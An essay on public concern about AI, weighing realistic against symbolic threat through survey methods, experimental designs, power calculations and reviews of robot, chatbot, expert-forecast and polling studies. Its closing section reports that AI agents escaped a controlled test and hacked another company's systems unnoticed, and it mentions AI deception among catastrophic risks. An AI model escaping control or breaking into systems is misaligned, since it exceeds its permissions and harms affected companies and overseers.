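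One response is to add general AI attitude to the regression. This helps, but any attitude scale contains error, so some of the influence of attitude will still appear as a false effect of threat, just as controlling for noisy heat ratings did not remove the link between ice cream and drowning. Controlling for attitude can also hide a real effect of threat. For example, a clerk may dislike AI because she expects to lose her job, and that dislike may be part of why the threat makes her concerned.

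Morgan and Mutz disagreed about party identification for the same reason. Among white respondents, the gap in support for Trump between people with and without a degree was 24.2 points before controlling for party and 9.7 points after. Mutz argued that the control was justified because people usually acquire a party early in life and keep it. This defence is weaker for AI, because few people can have held a settled attitude to it for that long. It is sensible to report the results with and without the attitude scale and treat them as a rough range.

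Measuring threat several months before concern doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who disliked AI in the autumn probably disliked it in the spring. It is better to measure both each time and see whether people whose sense of threat rises also become more concerned, though a frightening news story could still raise both at once. People whose sense of threat doesn't change also contribute nothing to the estimate. Morgan made this point about income. Of 55 voters in the panel who earned between $20,000 and $24,999 in 2012, 21 were in the same bracket four years later. Their incomes had no effect on the model's estimate, even though years of low pay might be what had turned them against the government. Similarly, a translator who has feared for her income since the first chatbots appeared would not affect an estimate of how threat changes concern.

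An analyst can also include an implausible complaint about AI, such as that it makes people catch more colds. Respondents who agree with it are probably expressing dislike of AI or agreeing with every item. If that item predicts concern nearly as well as the items about income and human uniqueness, the threat scores are mostly measuring something other than threat.

A person who is justifying a dislike may still be right about the threat. Some of the NHS psychologists avoided AI because they feared losing skills such as clinical judgement. Pye and colleagues leave open whether these psychologists were protecting a professional identity or responding to a real trade-off, and point to early medical research in which exposure to AI reduced doctors' engagement in diagnostic reasoning. A regression can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes no data on what happens to the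 psychologists' skills.

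## Changing one kind of threat by experiment

In surveys, people who perceive one kind of threat from AI usually perceive the other too, and a general dislike of AI can raise both. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning people to read about different losses. People who dislike AI, or who agree with every statement, are then spread roughly evenly across the groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference in concern between the groups.

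Random assignment separates the two threats only if the message raises one and leaves the other unchanged. Researchers have to check this by measuring both threats in every group, and they have to measure concern or policy support after people read the message. The comparison group should also read the same basic news as the other groups, which it did not do in the Georgian experiment on the invented Abirians.

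### A design with four groups

The usual solution is to divide participants into four groups, which read about a realistic threat, a symbolic threat, both, or neither. For example, every message could begin with "Several publishers have begun to use AI to translate novels," and the next two sentences would differ between groups.

| Group | Sentence about income | Sentence about meaning |
|---|---|---|
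| Neither threat | Translators earn as much as they did before. | Readers say that a translated novel still feels like one person speaking to another. |
| Realistic threat | Translators earn a third less than they did before. | Readers say that a translated novel still feels like one person speaking to another. |
| Symbolic threat | Translators earn as much as they did before. | Readers say that a translated novel no longer feels like one person speaking to another. |
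| Both threats | Translators earn a third less than they did before. | Readers say that a translated novel no longer feels like one person speaking to another. |

Every message covers both income and meaning, even where nothing has been lost. If the symbolic message left out income, many people would assume that translators were losing money too. However, the reassuring sentences may push a threat below its usual level. A fifth group that reads only the opening sentence would show whether a difference comes from alarm in one group or reassurance in another.

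The symbolic message might still raise realistic threat, since a reader could reason that disappointed customers will stop buying novels and translators will suffer later. Researchers should try the messages on a separate sample first and rewrite any that raise the wrong threat. They should also write several sets of messages, about different kinds of work, so the result doesn't depend on how people feel about novels. Because the news is invented, they have to tell participants so at the end.

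Suppose the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in concern between two groups. This is a small difference. If half of one group scored above a certain level of concern, about 58 per cent of the other group would. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.842 is the value that gives an 80 per cent chance. Four groups therefore need 1,572 people. Researchers can also compare all 786 people who read about lost income with the 786 who didn't, and that comparison can detect a difference of 0.14.

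The same sample is much less able to show whether the threats strengthen or weaken each other. If the realistic message raises concern by 0.2 on its own but by only 0.1 when people also read the symbolic message, the researchers would need about 3,140 people per group to detect that difference.

The check that each message changes only its intended threat must also be precise. A small study could find no statistically significant effect of the symbolic message on realistic threat even if the true effect is large. With 70 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error is about 0.33 standard deviations. With 786 on each side, it is about 0.10, which is small enough to rule out all but a slight effect.

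The messages may also differ in strength. Suppose the income message raises realistic threat by 0.5 standard deviations and concern by 0.20, while the message about meaning raises symbolic threat by only 0.2 and concern by 0.10. The income message raises concern more, but concern rises by 0.4 per standard deviation of realistic threat and by 0.5 per standard deviation of symbolic threat, so a stronger message about meaning might well have had the larger effect.

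### When one message raises both threats

In an early experiment, a single message about robots increased both kinds of perceived threat. Złotowski and colleagues showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks, presenting the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow them. People shown the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat both to jobs, resources and safety and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and more strongly opposed robotics research.

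This is good evidence that a description of a machine can change how threatening people find machines in general, but it can't show which threat turned people against the research. Suppose, with invented figures, that the autonomous version raised realistic threat by 0.4 standard deviations, identity threat by 0.3 and opposition by 0.2. That result would fit if only realistic threat mattered and each standard deviation of it added 0.5 to opposition, or if only identity threat mattered and each standard deviation added 0.67. Many combinations would fit equally well, because there is one observed change in opposition and two unknown effects.

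The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each threat. Both threats accounted for part of the increase in opposition, and realistic threat was often the stronger. But the researchers randomly assigned people to a video, not to a level of threat. The analysis therefore relies on the correlation between threat and opposition among people who saw the same video, so it has the weaknesses of any survey regression. For example, if the scale for realistic threat was more reliable than the scale for symbolic threat, that difference could have made realistic threat look stronger.

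The message also came close to describing a danger. People may be unable to stop a robot that can disregard commands, and control over machines is a tangible good. Identity threat may have risen for a separate reason, such as the idea that only humans make their own choices, or simply because alarmed people agree more readily with alarming statements.

A message doesn't have to leave the other threat completely unchanged if researchers have two messages that raise the threats in different proportions. Suppose one message raises realistic threat by 0.4, symbolic threat by 0.1 and concern by 0.18. Another raises them by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.12. If r and s are the effects of the two threats on concern, then

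0.4r + 0.1s = 0.18

0.1r + 0.4s = 0.12

which gives r = 0.4 and s = 0.2. This works only if the messages affect concern through these two threats and in no other way, which is a strong assumption.

It is hard to find a message that raises symbolic threat alone. Making a machine look more human seems a likely way to do it, because it blurs the boundary between people and machines. Yogeeswaran and colleagues tested this with four versions of a four-minute documentary-style video. Participants saw an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes modelled on its engineer, or NAO, a small robot that is clearly a machine. The video said either that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis, weightlifting, chess and problem-solving, or only that they could perform these tasks.

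In a pilot study with 85 people, viewers rated the android as more humanlike than NAO (5.10 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale) but no more capable. In the main study, the android made robots seem more threatening than NAO did, but only when people were told in the video that the robots outperformed humans. In that case, the change in appearance raised perceived realistic threat (to jobs, safety and resources) as well as perceived threat to human identity, and made people less willing to support robotics research. One possible reason is that a machine seems a more plausible replacement for a person if it looks like one and works better.

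When the video made no comparison with humans, the two robots did not differ significantly in how threatening they seemed. Those groups had only 71 and 72 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of at least about 0.47 standard deviations, so appearance alone may have a smaller effect that the study missed.

People also mention both kinds of threat when they give their reactions in their own words. Ferrari and colleagues describe research by Kamide and others on the comments of 900 Japanese people who had watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, and many feared for human relations and human identity.

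Autonomy can have effects besides threat. In *Robocalypse?*, an experiment with 163 German university students, participants felt more conflicted about a robot when it was described as more autonomous, although they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how conflicted they felt was no longer statistically significant with added controls. A message about autonomy might therefore make a machine seem both more useful and more dangerous, and its effect on support for a policy would combine the two.

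### Autonomy, feeling and support for bans

Stories about AI usually combine autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the two in four preregistered experiments, in which 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. When a breeze cooled the room, the autonomous Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

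Afterwards, people rated how harmful AI in general might be, for instance to future generations. They also answered three "AI caution" questions about their support for banning advanced developments such as AI-enhanced humans. Across the experiments, people who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

The first experiment varied only autonomy. People who read about an autonomous Corion perceived more harm (by 0.28 standard deviations) but did not support bans significantly more. The second experiment varied only sentience, which raised perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.30. The third and fourth experiments each used four groups, with Corion described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In both experiments, autonomy raised perceived harm but had no significant effect on support for bans. Sentience no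 longer raised perceived harm, and it reduced support for bans in the third experiment but had no effect on it in the fourth.

The researchers suggest that sentience seemed threatening in the second experiment because it made people think of autonomy. The message did not mention autonomy, yet reading that Corion could feel led people to rate it as far more autonomous (by 1.64 standard deviations). The effect was much smaller in the third experiment, where every message also stated whether Corion was autonomous. That experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, so changes in the news may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result is a good reason to mention both income and meaning in every message about translated novels.

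Autonomy raised perceived harm but not support for bans. This doesn't show that perceived harm has no effect on support, because autonomy raised perceived harm only slightly. Even if the correlation between perceived harm and support were entirely causal, we would expect a very small change in support. For the three experiments that varied autonomy, the table shows this expected change, which is the effect on perceived harm multiplied by that correlation. Effects are in standard deviations, calculated from the published statistics.

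| People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Correlation of harm with support for bans | Expected change in support for bans | Margin of error for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | ±0.25 |
| 741 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | ±0.14 |
| 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | ±0.10 |

In every case the expected change is smaller than the margin of error. Pooling the three experiments would reduce the margin to about 0.08, roughly the size of the expected change. A single experiment would need more than 8,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.06. The experiments show that autonomy has no large effect on support for bans, but they can't rule out an effect of perceived harm.

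Other features of the study could also have hidden an effect. A person alarmed by an assistant that switches itself on may not connect it with a ban on AI-enhanced humans. Autonomy also made people more inclined to say that AIs deserve respectful treatment, which could make some of them reluctant to ban such systems. A question about limiting autonomous assistants would have matched the message more closely.

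The study gives even less evidence about which kind of threat matters. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of perceived harm and support for bans "collapse across realistic and symbolic threats". Someone who says AI may harm future generations could mean unemployment, extinction or the loss of something human. The last two experiments had the right number of groups, but the groups differed in what Corion could do, not in what people stood to lose. Following the same vignettes with a battery like the ten-item draft would show whether autonomy raises realistic threat more than symbolic threat.

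### Human-like language and appearance

Describing AI in human terms might seem a gentler way to change symbolic threat, since phrases such as "how the model thinks" credit a machine with something people regard as their own. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such language on Americans whose first language was English. Participants read seven or eight pages from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions, one with human-like language and one without. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

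Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The human-like language had little or no immediate effect on their answers. A fifth group read unedited articles on catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially, which showed that the questions could detect a change after a single reading.

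The finding fits the idea that what a text says about AI matters more than whether it uses words like "think". But most of the survey questions were about tangible matters such as control and work, and none was directly about what makes humans special. The closest was about whether AI would replace human interaction. Words like "think" could therefore have raised symbolic threat without the survey detecting it. Participants may also have already read so many descriptions of chatbots that "think" that one more made no difference.

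Another weakness is that the researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test after reading. Each main group had 200 people. The exclusions removed 38 who read the plain version about language models and 25 who read the human-like version, but only 9 or 10 from each group that read about recommendation systems. If the people who struggled with the plain version had different views of AI, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. Testing attention or reading ability before random assignment would avoid this problem.

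It is also unclear which threat changed people's minds in the group that read about catastrophic risks, because its articles differed from the others in subject, tone and how alarming they were. Other experiments have compared messages about extinction with messages about present harms, but both kinds of message can describe tangible losses.

*Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies with 1,128 Chinese participants. Yan measured realistic threat and threat to human uniqueness in separate studies. In two of the six studies, participants imagined working with either a warm, capable, humanlike AI or a limited, mechanical one. All participants in one study then read an article designed to arouse little realistic threat, and all those in the other read a more threatening article. The humanlike AI increased willingness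 to collaborate by 0.68 standard deviations in the low-threat study and 0.39 in the high-threat study.

Yan concludes that comparing the two studies can't identify an effect of threat, even though the results look as if realistic threat reduced the appeal of a humanlike partner. The studies used different samples and questionnaires, so the article was not the only difference between them, and the gap between their effects was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan calls for a single experiment that randomly assigns both the description and the threat.

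In the last of the six studies, participants saw a picture of either a more or a less humanlike robot. How humanlike it looked made no detectable overall difference to their willingness to collaborate with it. But among people who perceived a strong threat to human uniqueness, those who saw the more humanlike robot were less willing. Yan measured that threat after asking about collaboration, so people who had just said they didn't want to work with a robot may have justified their answer by agreeing that it threatened human uniqueness.

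Another problem is that each set had only six pictures, so the result might not apply to other robots. The humanlike robots may also have looked eerier, less familiar or less useful, and people did rate them as less competent.

### A label on a video

A label on a video comes closest to a message that raises only symbolic threat. In the study by Gabbiadini and colleagues, two groups watched the same clip of a basketball going through a hoop. The researchers told one group that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had made it, and the other that a professional video maker had. Two further groups saw flawed videos. In the AI-made one, the ball passed through the rim in an impossible way, and the human-made one was shaky and pixelated.

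Based on the published statistics, the AI label raised identity threat by about 0.43 standard deviations and realistic threat by about 0.19, and only the first increase was statistically significant. The label probably did raise identity threat more than realistic threat, but the difference of 0.24 is only just larger than its margin of error of roughly 0.22. A difference this size could easily have arisen by chance if the scales were unrelated, but they correlated at 0.80, so most of the random variation affected both in the same way.

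This makes sense, because a clip of a basketball shot doesn't take away anyone's income, while the label tells viewers that a machine can do something creative. But the confidence interval for the label's effect on realistic threat runs from about −0.14 to 0.52, so the study can't show that the label had no effect on it.

The AI label raised identity threat but had no significant effect on people's intentions to use AI tools. Neither threat predicted those intentions once the analysis included anxiety about interacting with AI. This is weak evidence against an effect of symbolic threat on concern, because people can use a tool that worries them, and a study of 138 people could easily miss a small effect.

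Several features of the study make even its main result uncertain. As in the study of human-like language, the researchers excluded people after random assignment, removing 37 of 175 for wrongly answering who had made the video. The people who missed or disbelieved the AI label may have differed from those who missed the human one. Before rating the threats, participants reported how they felt about knowing who made the clip, which drew extra attention to the label. Women made up 79 per cent of the sample. The two flawed videos were also not equivalent, because one showed an impossible event and the other was a bad recording.

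A larger study could keep the same clip and label and add a sentence saying whether the video maker had lost work. The label and the added sentence would then be the two factors in a four-group design.

### Simulated people

Only one of the studies of messages and machines described here varied realistic and symbolic threat independently, and its participants were agents controlled by a language model. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* describes a virtual town of 25 such agents, each with its own personality. The researchers divided the agents into two arbitrary groups and repeatedly told them how they felt. An agent might be told that it strongly felt physically threatened by the other group, that it felt its traditions were threatened, both, or neither. The agents then spent three simulated days planning their activities, meeting and talking.

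In a model of hourly rates, realistic threat increased hostile acts more than symbolic threat did, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16. Their interaction was −0.15, so adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference. Symbolic threat increased hostility mainly by making agents favour their own group, while realistic threat also increased it directly.

The researchers checked whether their messages worked as intended more thoroughly than is done in most experiments with people. They gave the agents threat questionnaires and also examined the language model's internal activity, where they found separate patterns for realistic and symbolic threat. Each kind of message activated the intended pattern. The design is a good model for an experiment with humans.

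However, the results are weak evidence about humans. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about physical danger leading to violence, as well as research on this theory. The agents may be reproducing what people write about threats, which can differ from what people do. They also have no bodies to injure or incomes to lose. Because the statements specified what the agents felt, the simulation left out the step where a person reads some news and decides whether it is threatening.

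Using arbitrary groups may have favoured realistic threat. Such groups have no religion, craft or history, so a statement that their traditions are under threat has little to refer to, whereas physical danger needs no background. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that weak group identities should reduce both kinds of threat, and they note that the agents did report feeling symbolic threat. The two statements may still have differed in strength, since being "physically threatened" sounds more urgent than having one's traditions threatened. The study would have needed to test each kind of threat at several strengths to separate the effect of kind from that of intensity.

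The number of observations also makes the results look more certain than they are. The main model's 37,105 observations all came from agents that relied on the same family of language models. A quirk of that family could affect every agent, and running the town for longer would not reveal it. The researchers warn that such models have limited diversity and probably reflect Western, educated and wealthy societies.

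This simulation also differs from concern about AI because the agents were hostile to other simulated townspeople, while survey respondents judge a technology. Few people who worry about AI have any opportunity to attack it. Still, agents could be a cheap way to find badly worded messages before an experiment. Researchers could try the messages about translated novels on simulated readers, rewrite the ones that raise the wrong threat, and then give the messages to 1,572 people. If the people and the agents reacted differently, researchers would use the people's answers.

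## Comparing concern with personal stakes and evidence of harm

Threat scales and experiments measure what people perceive. To test whether concern about AI also follows concrete harm, analysts must compare that concern with something other than people's answers about threat. Published data allow three such comparisons, but if concern doesn't follow harm, a symbolic motive is only one possible reason.

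| Comparison | What we would expect if concern follows concrete harm | Other reasons the pattern might not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Concern and personal stakes | People whose jobs AI is more likely to take are more worried. | People fear for their children, their neighbours or the country. |
| Public and expert estimates | Both groups give similar probabilities to the same harm. | Experts disagree with one another, or have stakes of their own. |
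| Concern before and after an incident | Concern rises, mainly about the kind of harm that occurred. | People already expected such incidents, or never heard about them. |

### Do people with more to lose worry more?

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. The polling organization More in Common recruited them to match national quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. Google DeepMind, with which Jacobs is affiliated, supported the survey. Among employed respondents, 40 per cent of white-collar workers and 29 per cent of manual and service workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace them within ten years. Jacobs notes that this matches research on which tasks AI can automate.

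People's beliefs about their own jobs seem to roughly follow their exposure to AI. But the comparison uses only two very broad groups. A surgeon and a data-entry clerk are both white-collar workers, though the clerk is surely easier to replace. A more precise test would score each occupation's exposure to AI and check whether that score predicts worry within each group. The question also measures what people believe about the risk, not how concerned they are about it.

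The Indian sample may account for some of the gap, but it probably isn't the main explanation. It came from an online panel, so 84 per cent of it was white-collar, and Indian respondents were more worried about automation than the others. But if each country supplied the same number of workers, and 55 per cent of Indians and 33 per cent of everyone else expected to lose their jobs, whatever their occupation, the gap would be only about 3 points, compared with the 12 Jacobs found.

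Jacobs also wanted to know what people would lose along with a job. Respondents rated how important various features of work were to them, and Jacobs assigned most workers to one of four profiles based on what they rated highest. Jacobs also asked respondents at what point they would quit if offered a guaranteed income for life outside the job, starting at 60 per cent of current salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent.

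| Profile | Share of classified workers | What they rated highest | Median income needed to quit, as a share of salary | What most would do without the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | Purpose, learning and contributing to society | 90% | Volunteering or caregiving (57%) |
| Transactional | 26% | Pay and benefits | 80% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Community | 23% | Belonging and meeting people | 80% | Volunteering or caregiving (51%) |
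| Status-driven | 17% | Social status or recognition | 70% | Another job, a business or similar work (55%) |

The profiles were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between white-collar and manual work, so an analyst can't assume that professionals fear losing a vocation while cleaners fear only losing their wages.

Jacobs expected the three groups with non-monetary motives to be the most concerned about AI's effect on their employment, but the results were mixed. Transactional workers were the most worried both overall and about society. Community-oriented and status-driven workers were more worried about their own jobs, and status-driven workers were less worried about society. This makes sense if status-driven workers see AI as a threat to their status, since they would lose rank only if AI took over their own jobs. However, they were also willing to quit for the lowest income.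 Jacobs suggests that a guaranteed income would free them to seek recognition elsewhere.

The profiles may differ partly because their members live in different countries. More than two-thirds of the status-driven workers lived in Denmark or India, where people thought AI would be worse for their own jobs than for society. About two-thirds of the transactional workers lived in Britain or the United States, where people thought the reverse. Jacobs reports that the main patterns also hold within each of the three Western countries, which makes this explanation less likely but leaves the size of the pooled differences uncertain.

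The profiles also don't cleanly separate workers with a tangible stake from those with a symbolic one. Nearly a third of the classified workers tied on their highest rating, and Jacobs assigned them to the profile whose top score was rarer among workers. A nurse who rated pay and purpose as equally important would therefore usually count as intrinsic, though she would lose both if she lost her job. The status profile is probably the noisiest of the four because it depends on a single item.

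Even so, the survey gives some evidence that non-monetary losses affect how people react. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would quit for less money, and this difference was larger among intrinsic and community-oriented workers than among transactional ones. Perhaps a job loses some of its meaning once a person expects a machine to do it. But Jacobs warns that pessimistic people may simply expect less in general, from employers and from AI. Among workers who expected AI to harm their industry, those with non-monetary motives also became more pessimistic about politics than transactional workers did.

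### Beliefs, experience and the cost of losing a job

General beliefs about the economy may predict worry better than a person's circumstances do. The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of more than 1,500 American workers. Those who thought good jobs were hard to find, thought America no longer valued hard work, or were dissatisfied with their own careers were 18 to 26 percentage points more likely than others to see AI as a threat to jobs. Education, age and political affiliation made no statistically significant difference.

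The researchers then used a Shapley decomposition to compare how much three sets of predictors contributed to explaining worry. This method averages what each predictor adds over every possible order of entering the predictors, so the results do not depend on which is entered first. Beliefs accounted for 47 per cent of the explanatory power for worry about jobs in general, use of AI for 37 or 38 per cent, and personal characteristics such as income and age for about 16 per cent. The results for worry about one's own career were almost the same.

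These shares add up to 100, so they divide only the differences between workers that the model explains, not all of them. If the model explained 20 per cent of the differences, beliefs would account for only about 9 of those 20 points. Demographics alone seem to explain little. The website Clearer Thinking found in October 2025 that its demographic model explained only 8 per cent of the variance in concern about AI. Only spirituality and being a woman had more than negligible effects, and both effects were very modest.

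This does not show that symbolic threats matter more than realistic ones, because the researchers grouped the two together. Their set of beliefs included both a tangible concern, that good jobs are scarce, and a concern about values, that nobody values hard work any more. Believing that good jobs are scarce is also close to believing that AI will make them scarcer, so the predictor partly measures the same thing as the outcome.

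A European study shows larger differences between social groups. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports on a spring 2025 YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries. About a third saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, a third as an opportunity and a third as both. In the United Kingdom, 58 per cent of people who called themselves working class saw a threat, compared with 32 per cent of those who called themselves middle or upper class. So did 41 per cent of British women and 34 per cent of British men. Florian Stoeckel, who led the study, found similar divisions in all eight countries despite their different wages and welfare systems.

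This seems to contradict Jacobs, who found that white-collar workers were more likely to expect AI to replace them. The surveys took place a year apart and asked different questions, and neither "working class" nor "white-collar" has a fixed boundary, which may explain the difference. But both results could also be right, because a person's stake depends on how much they would lose with the job as well as how likely they are to lose it. Suppose a programmer has a 40 per cent chance of losing her job and would find another in three months, while a warehouse worker has a 20 per cent chance and would be out of work for a year. The programmer's expected loss is 1.2 months' pay and the warehouse worker's is 2.4 months'. If an analyst measured only exposure, the warehouse worker's greater worry would look irrational.

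AI users were less worried than non-users in both the American and the European surveys. In the Exeter study, 48 per cent of British non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 21 per cent of users. Americans who didn't use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to their own careers. The Economic Innovation Group suggests that people who use AI learn its limitations or see how it could help them. Worried people may also avoid AI, or people may use it because their jobs benefit from it. Jacobs found a different pattern in India, where people who actively used AI at work were more likely to expect it to automate their own jobs but saw less of a threat to society. Using AI may therefore make people less worried about society without reassuring them about their own work.

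### Why weak self-interest doesn't show a symbolic motive

Many people worry about losses they don't expect to suffer themselves. In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, 42 per cent of workers saw AI as a threat to jobs in general, but only 24 per cent saw a threat to their own career. So at least 18 per cent saw a threat to other people's jobs but not their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reported that Americans expected job losses but workers didn't expect their own jobs to disappear.

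*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, the highest figure for any age group. Few people of that age have many years of work ahead of them, and their age group was also the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (63 per cent, against 72 per cent of people aged 50 to 64). If fear of unemployment were the main cause of concern, we would expect older people to be less concerned than younger people.

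Older people's concern about AI may be realistic rather than symbolic. As in the disputes over busing and the 2016 election, a concern can be realistic without being about one's own losses. A retired bus driver may worry that his granddaughter will never earn a living as an illustrator. He may also have tangible stakes outside work, such as the risk of fraud by someone who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice.

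A strong link between concern and job exposure to AI doesn't rule out a symbolic motive. An illustrator's job is more exposed to AI than a bus driver's, but she also has more of her identity invested in her work. If illustrators turn out to be very concerned, a threat to their income and a threat to their vocation would explain it equally well.

A survey could better distinguish realistic from symbolic threat by asking separately how respondents expect AI to affect their own income, the incomes of their family and close friends, and the incomes of people in general. If retired people's concern mostly follows the effects they expect on other people's incomes, it reflects realistic threat. If many of them are concerned but expect no tangible loss to anyone, and say that AI threatens what it means to be human, a symbolic explanation becomes much more plausible.

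### Public and expert estimates

Even people with a great deal at stake can exaggerate a danger. To check for exaggeration, researchers would want to know whether people's risk beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Researchers cannot judge calibration from a single event. Suppose one person gives a 5 per cent chance to an AI catastrophe by 2030, another gives it 20 per cent, and no catastrophe happens. That outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second (0.95/0.80), so it is weak evidence about who was right.

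Since the outcomes aren't known yet, researchers compare public estimates with expert ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm of different severities within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

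The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. The estimate for competition between AI developers or states was 16.6 per cent. Even with practical safeguards, the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

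These experts don't think fears of tangible harm from AI are baseless. But Saeri and his colleagues warn that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The categories also combine very unequal outcomes, so an expert who thought only of a $100 billion financial loss could give the same answer as one who thought of a million deaths. The panel may also have attracted people who take AI risks more seriously than other experts do.

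People could later check the estimates, at least roughly. If each of 18 risks has at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, then on average at least 1.8 of them should reach that level by late 2030, even if the risks are related. However, one pathogen designed with AI could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition, so the final count could be zero or several without showing much about the panel's judgement. Governments may also add safeguards, and then no one could test the forecast for a world without them.

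Other experts are much more optimistic about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts from August to October 2024. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Fifteen per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 per cent of the public.

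Pew's results are compatible with the Delphi study's, because an expert can expect AI to do more good than harm and still give it a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pew's results also don't show that the public exaggerates particular harms, because "more concerned than excited" describes an overall reaction, not an estimate of risk.

Experts also have personal stakes in AI. Three-quarters of Pew's experts, but only a quarter of the public, expected AI to benefit them personally. Among the experts, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Perhaps people who work at these companies know more about their precautions, or find it harder to distrust an employer. In either case, an analyst who treats expert opinion as the standard should first find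 out who the experts are and who employs them.

A fairer comparison puts identical questions to both groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this for the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which ran the survey with several partners, the participants were 69 economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If this also holds for the public, asking people when AI will be able to do most office work would miss the more important disagreement. It would be better to ask how many people would have jobs if AI could do that work by a given year.

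When experts disagree, the public's estimates should be compared with the whole range of expert opinion, not a single figure. Saeri and his colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters gave about a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of an existential threat from AI being realized within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A member of the public who said 5 per cent by 2036 would seem alarmist compared with the first estimate and complacent compared with the second. An answer within the range of expert opinion gives no reason to suspect a symbolic motive, but one outside it needs an explanation.

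Comparing how experts and the public rank different harms may also help. If experts rated cyberattacks as much more dangerous than job losses, and the public ranked them the other way round, that would suggest that the public weighs something besides expected damage. This could be the meaning of work, or it could be familiarity, since most people know someone who has lost a job and few know anyone who has suffered a cyberattack.

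Short-term forecasts can settle some of these disputes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that repeatedly asks experts, very accurate forecasters and members of the public the same questions. Some questions are about AI's effect on human society by 2040, but others will be resolved much sooner, such as those about progress on a test of how long a task AI can complete. If the public does as well as the experts on the short-term questions, its worries about more distant harms will deserve more weight, though skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting social effects.

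### Did concern rise after the incidents of summer 2026?

If concern follows evidence, it should rise when people learn of new harm. OpenAI said that its AI agents escaped from a controlled test over the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company noticed at first. Reuters reported this in September along with a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 per cent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. Reuters called the new figure the highest since polling on the question began in March.

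A rise of 3 points is weak evidence of a change. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gave a stronger impression in the same month. But Quinnipiac University found no increase on its question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55 per cent in its March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53 per cent in its release at the end of September.

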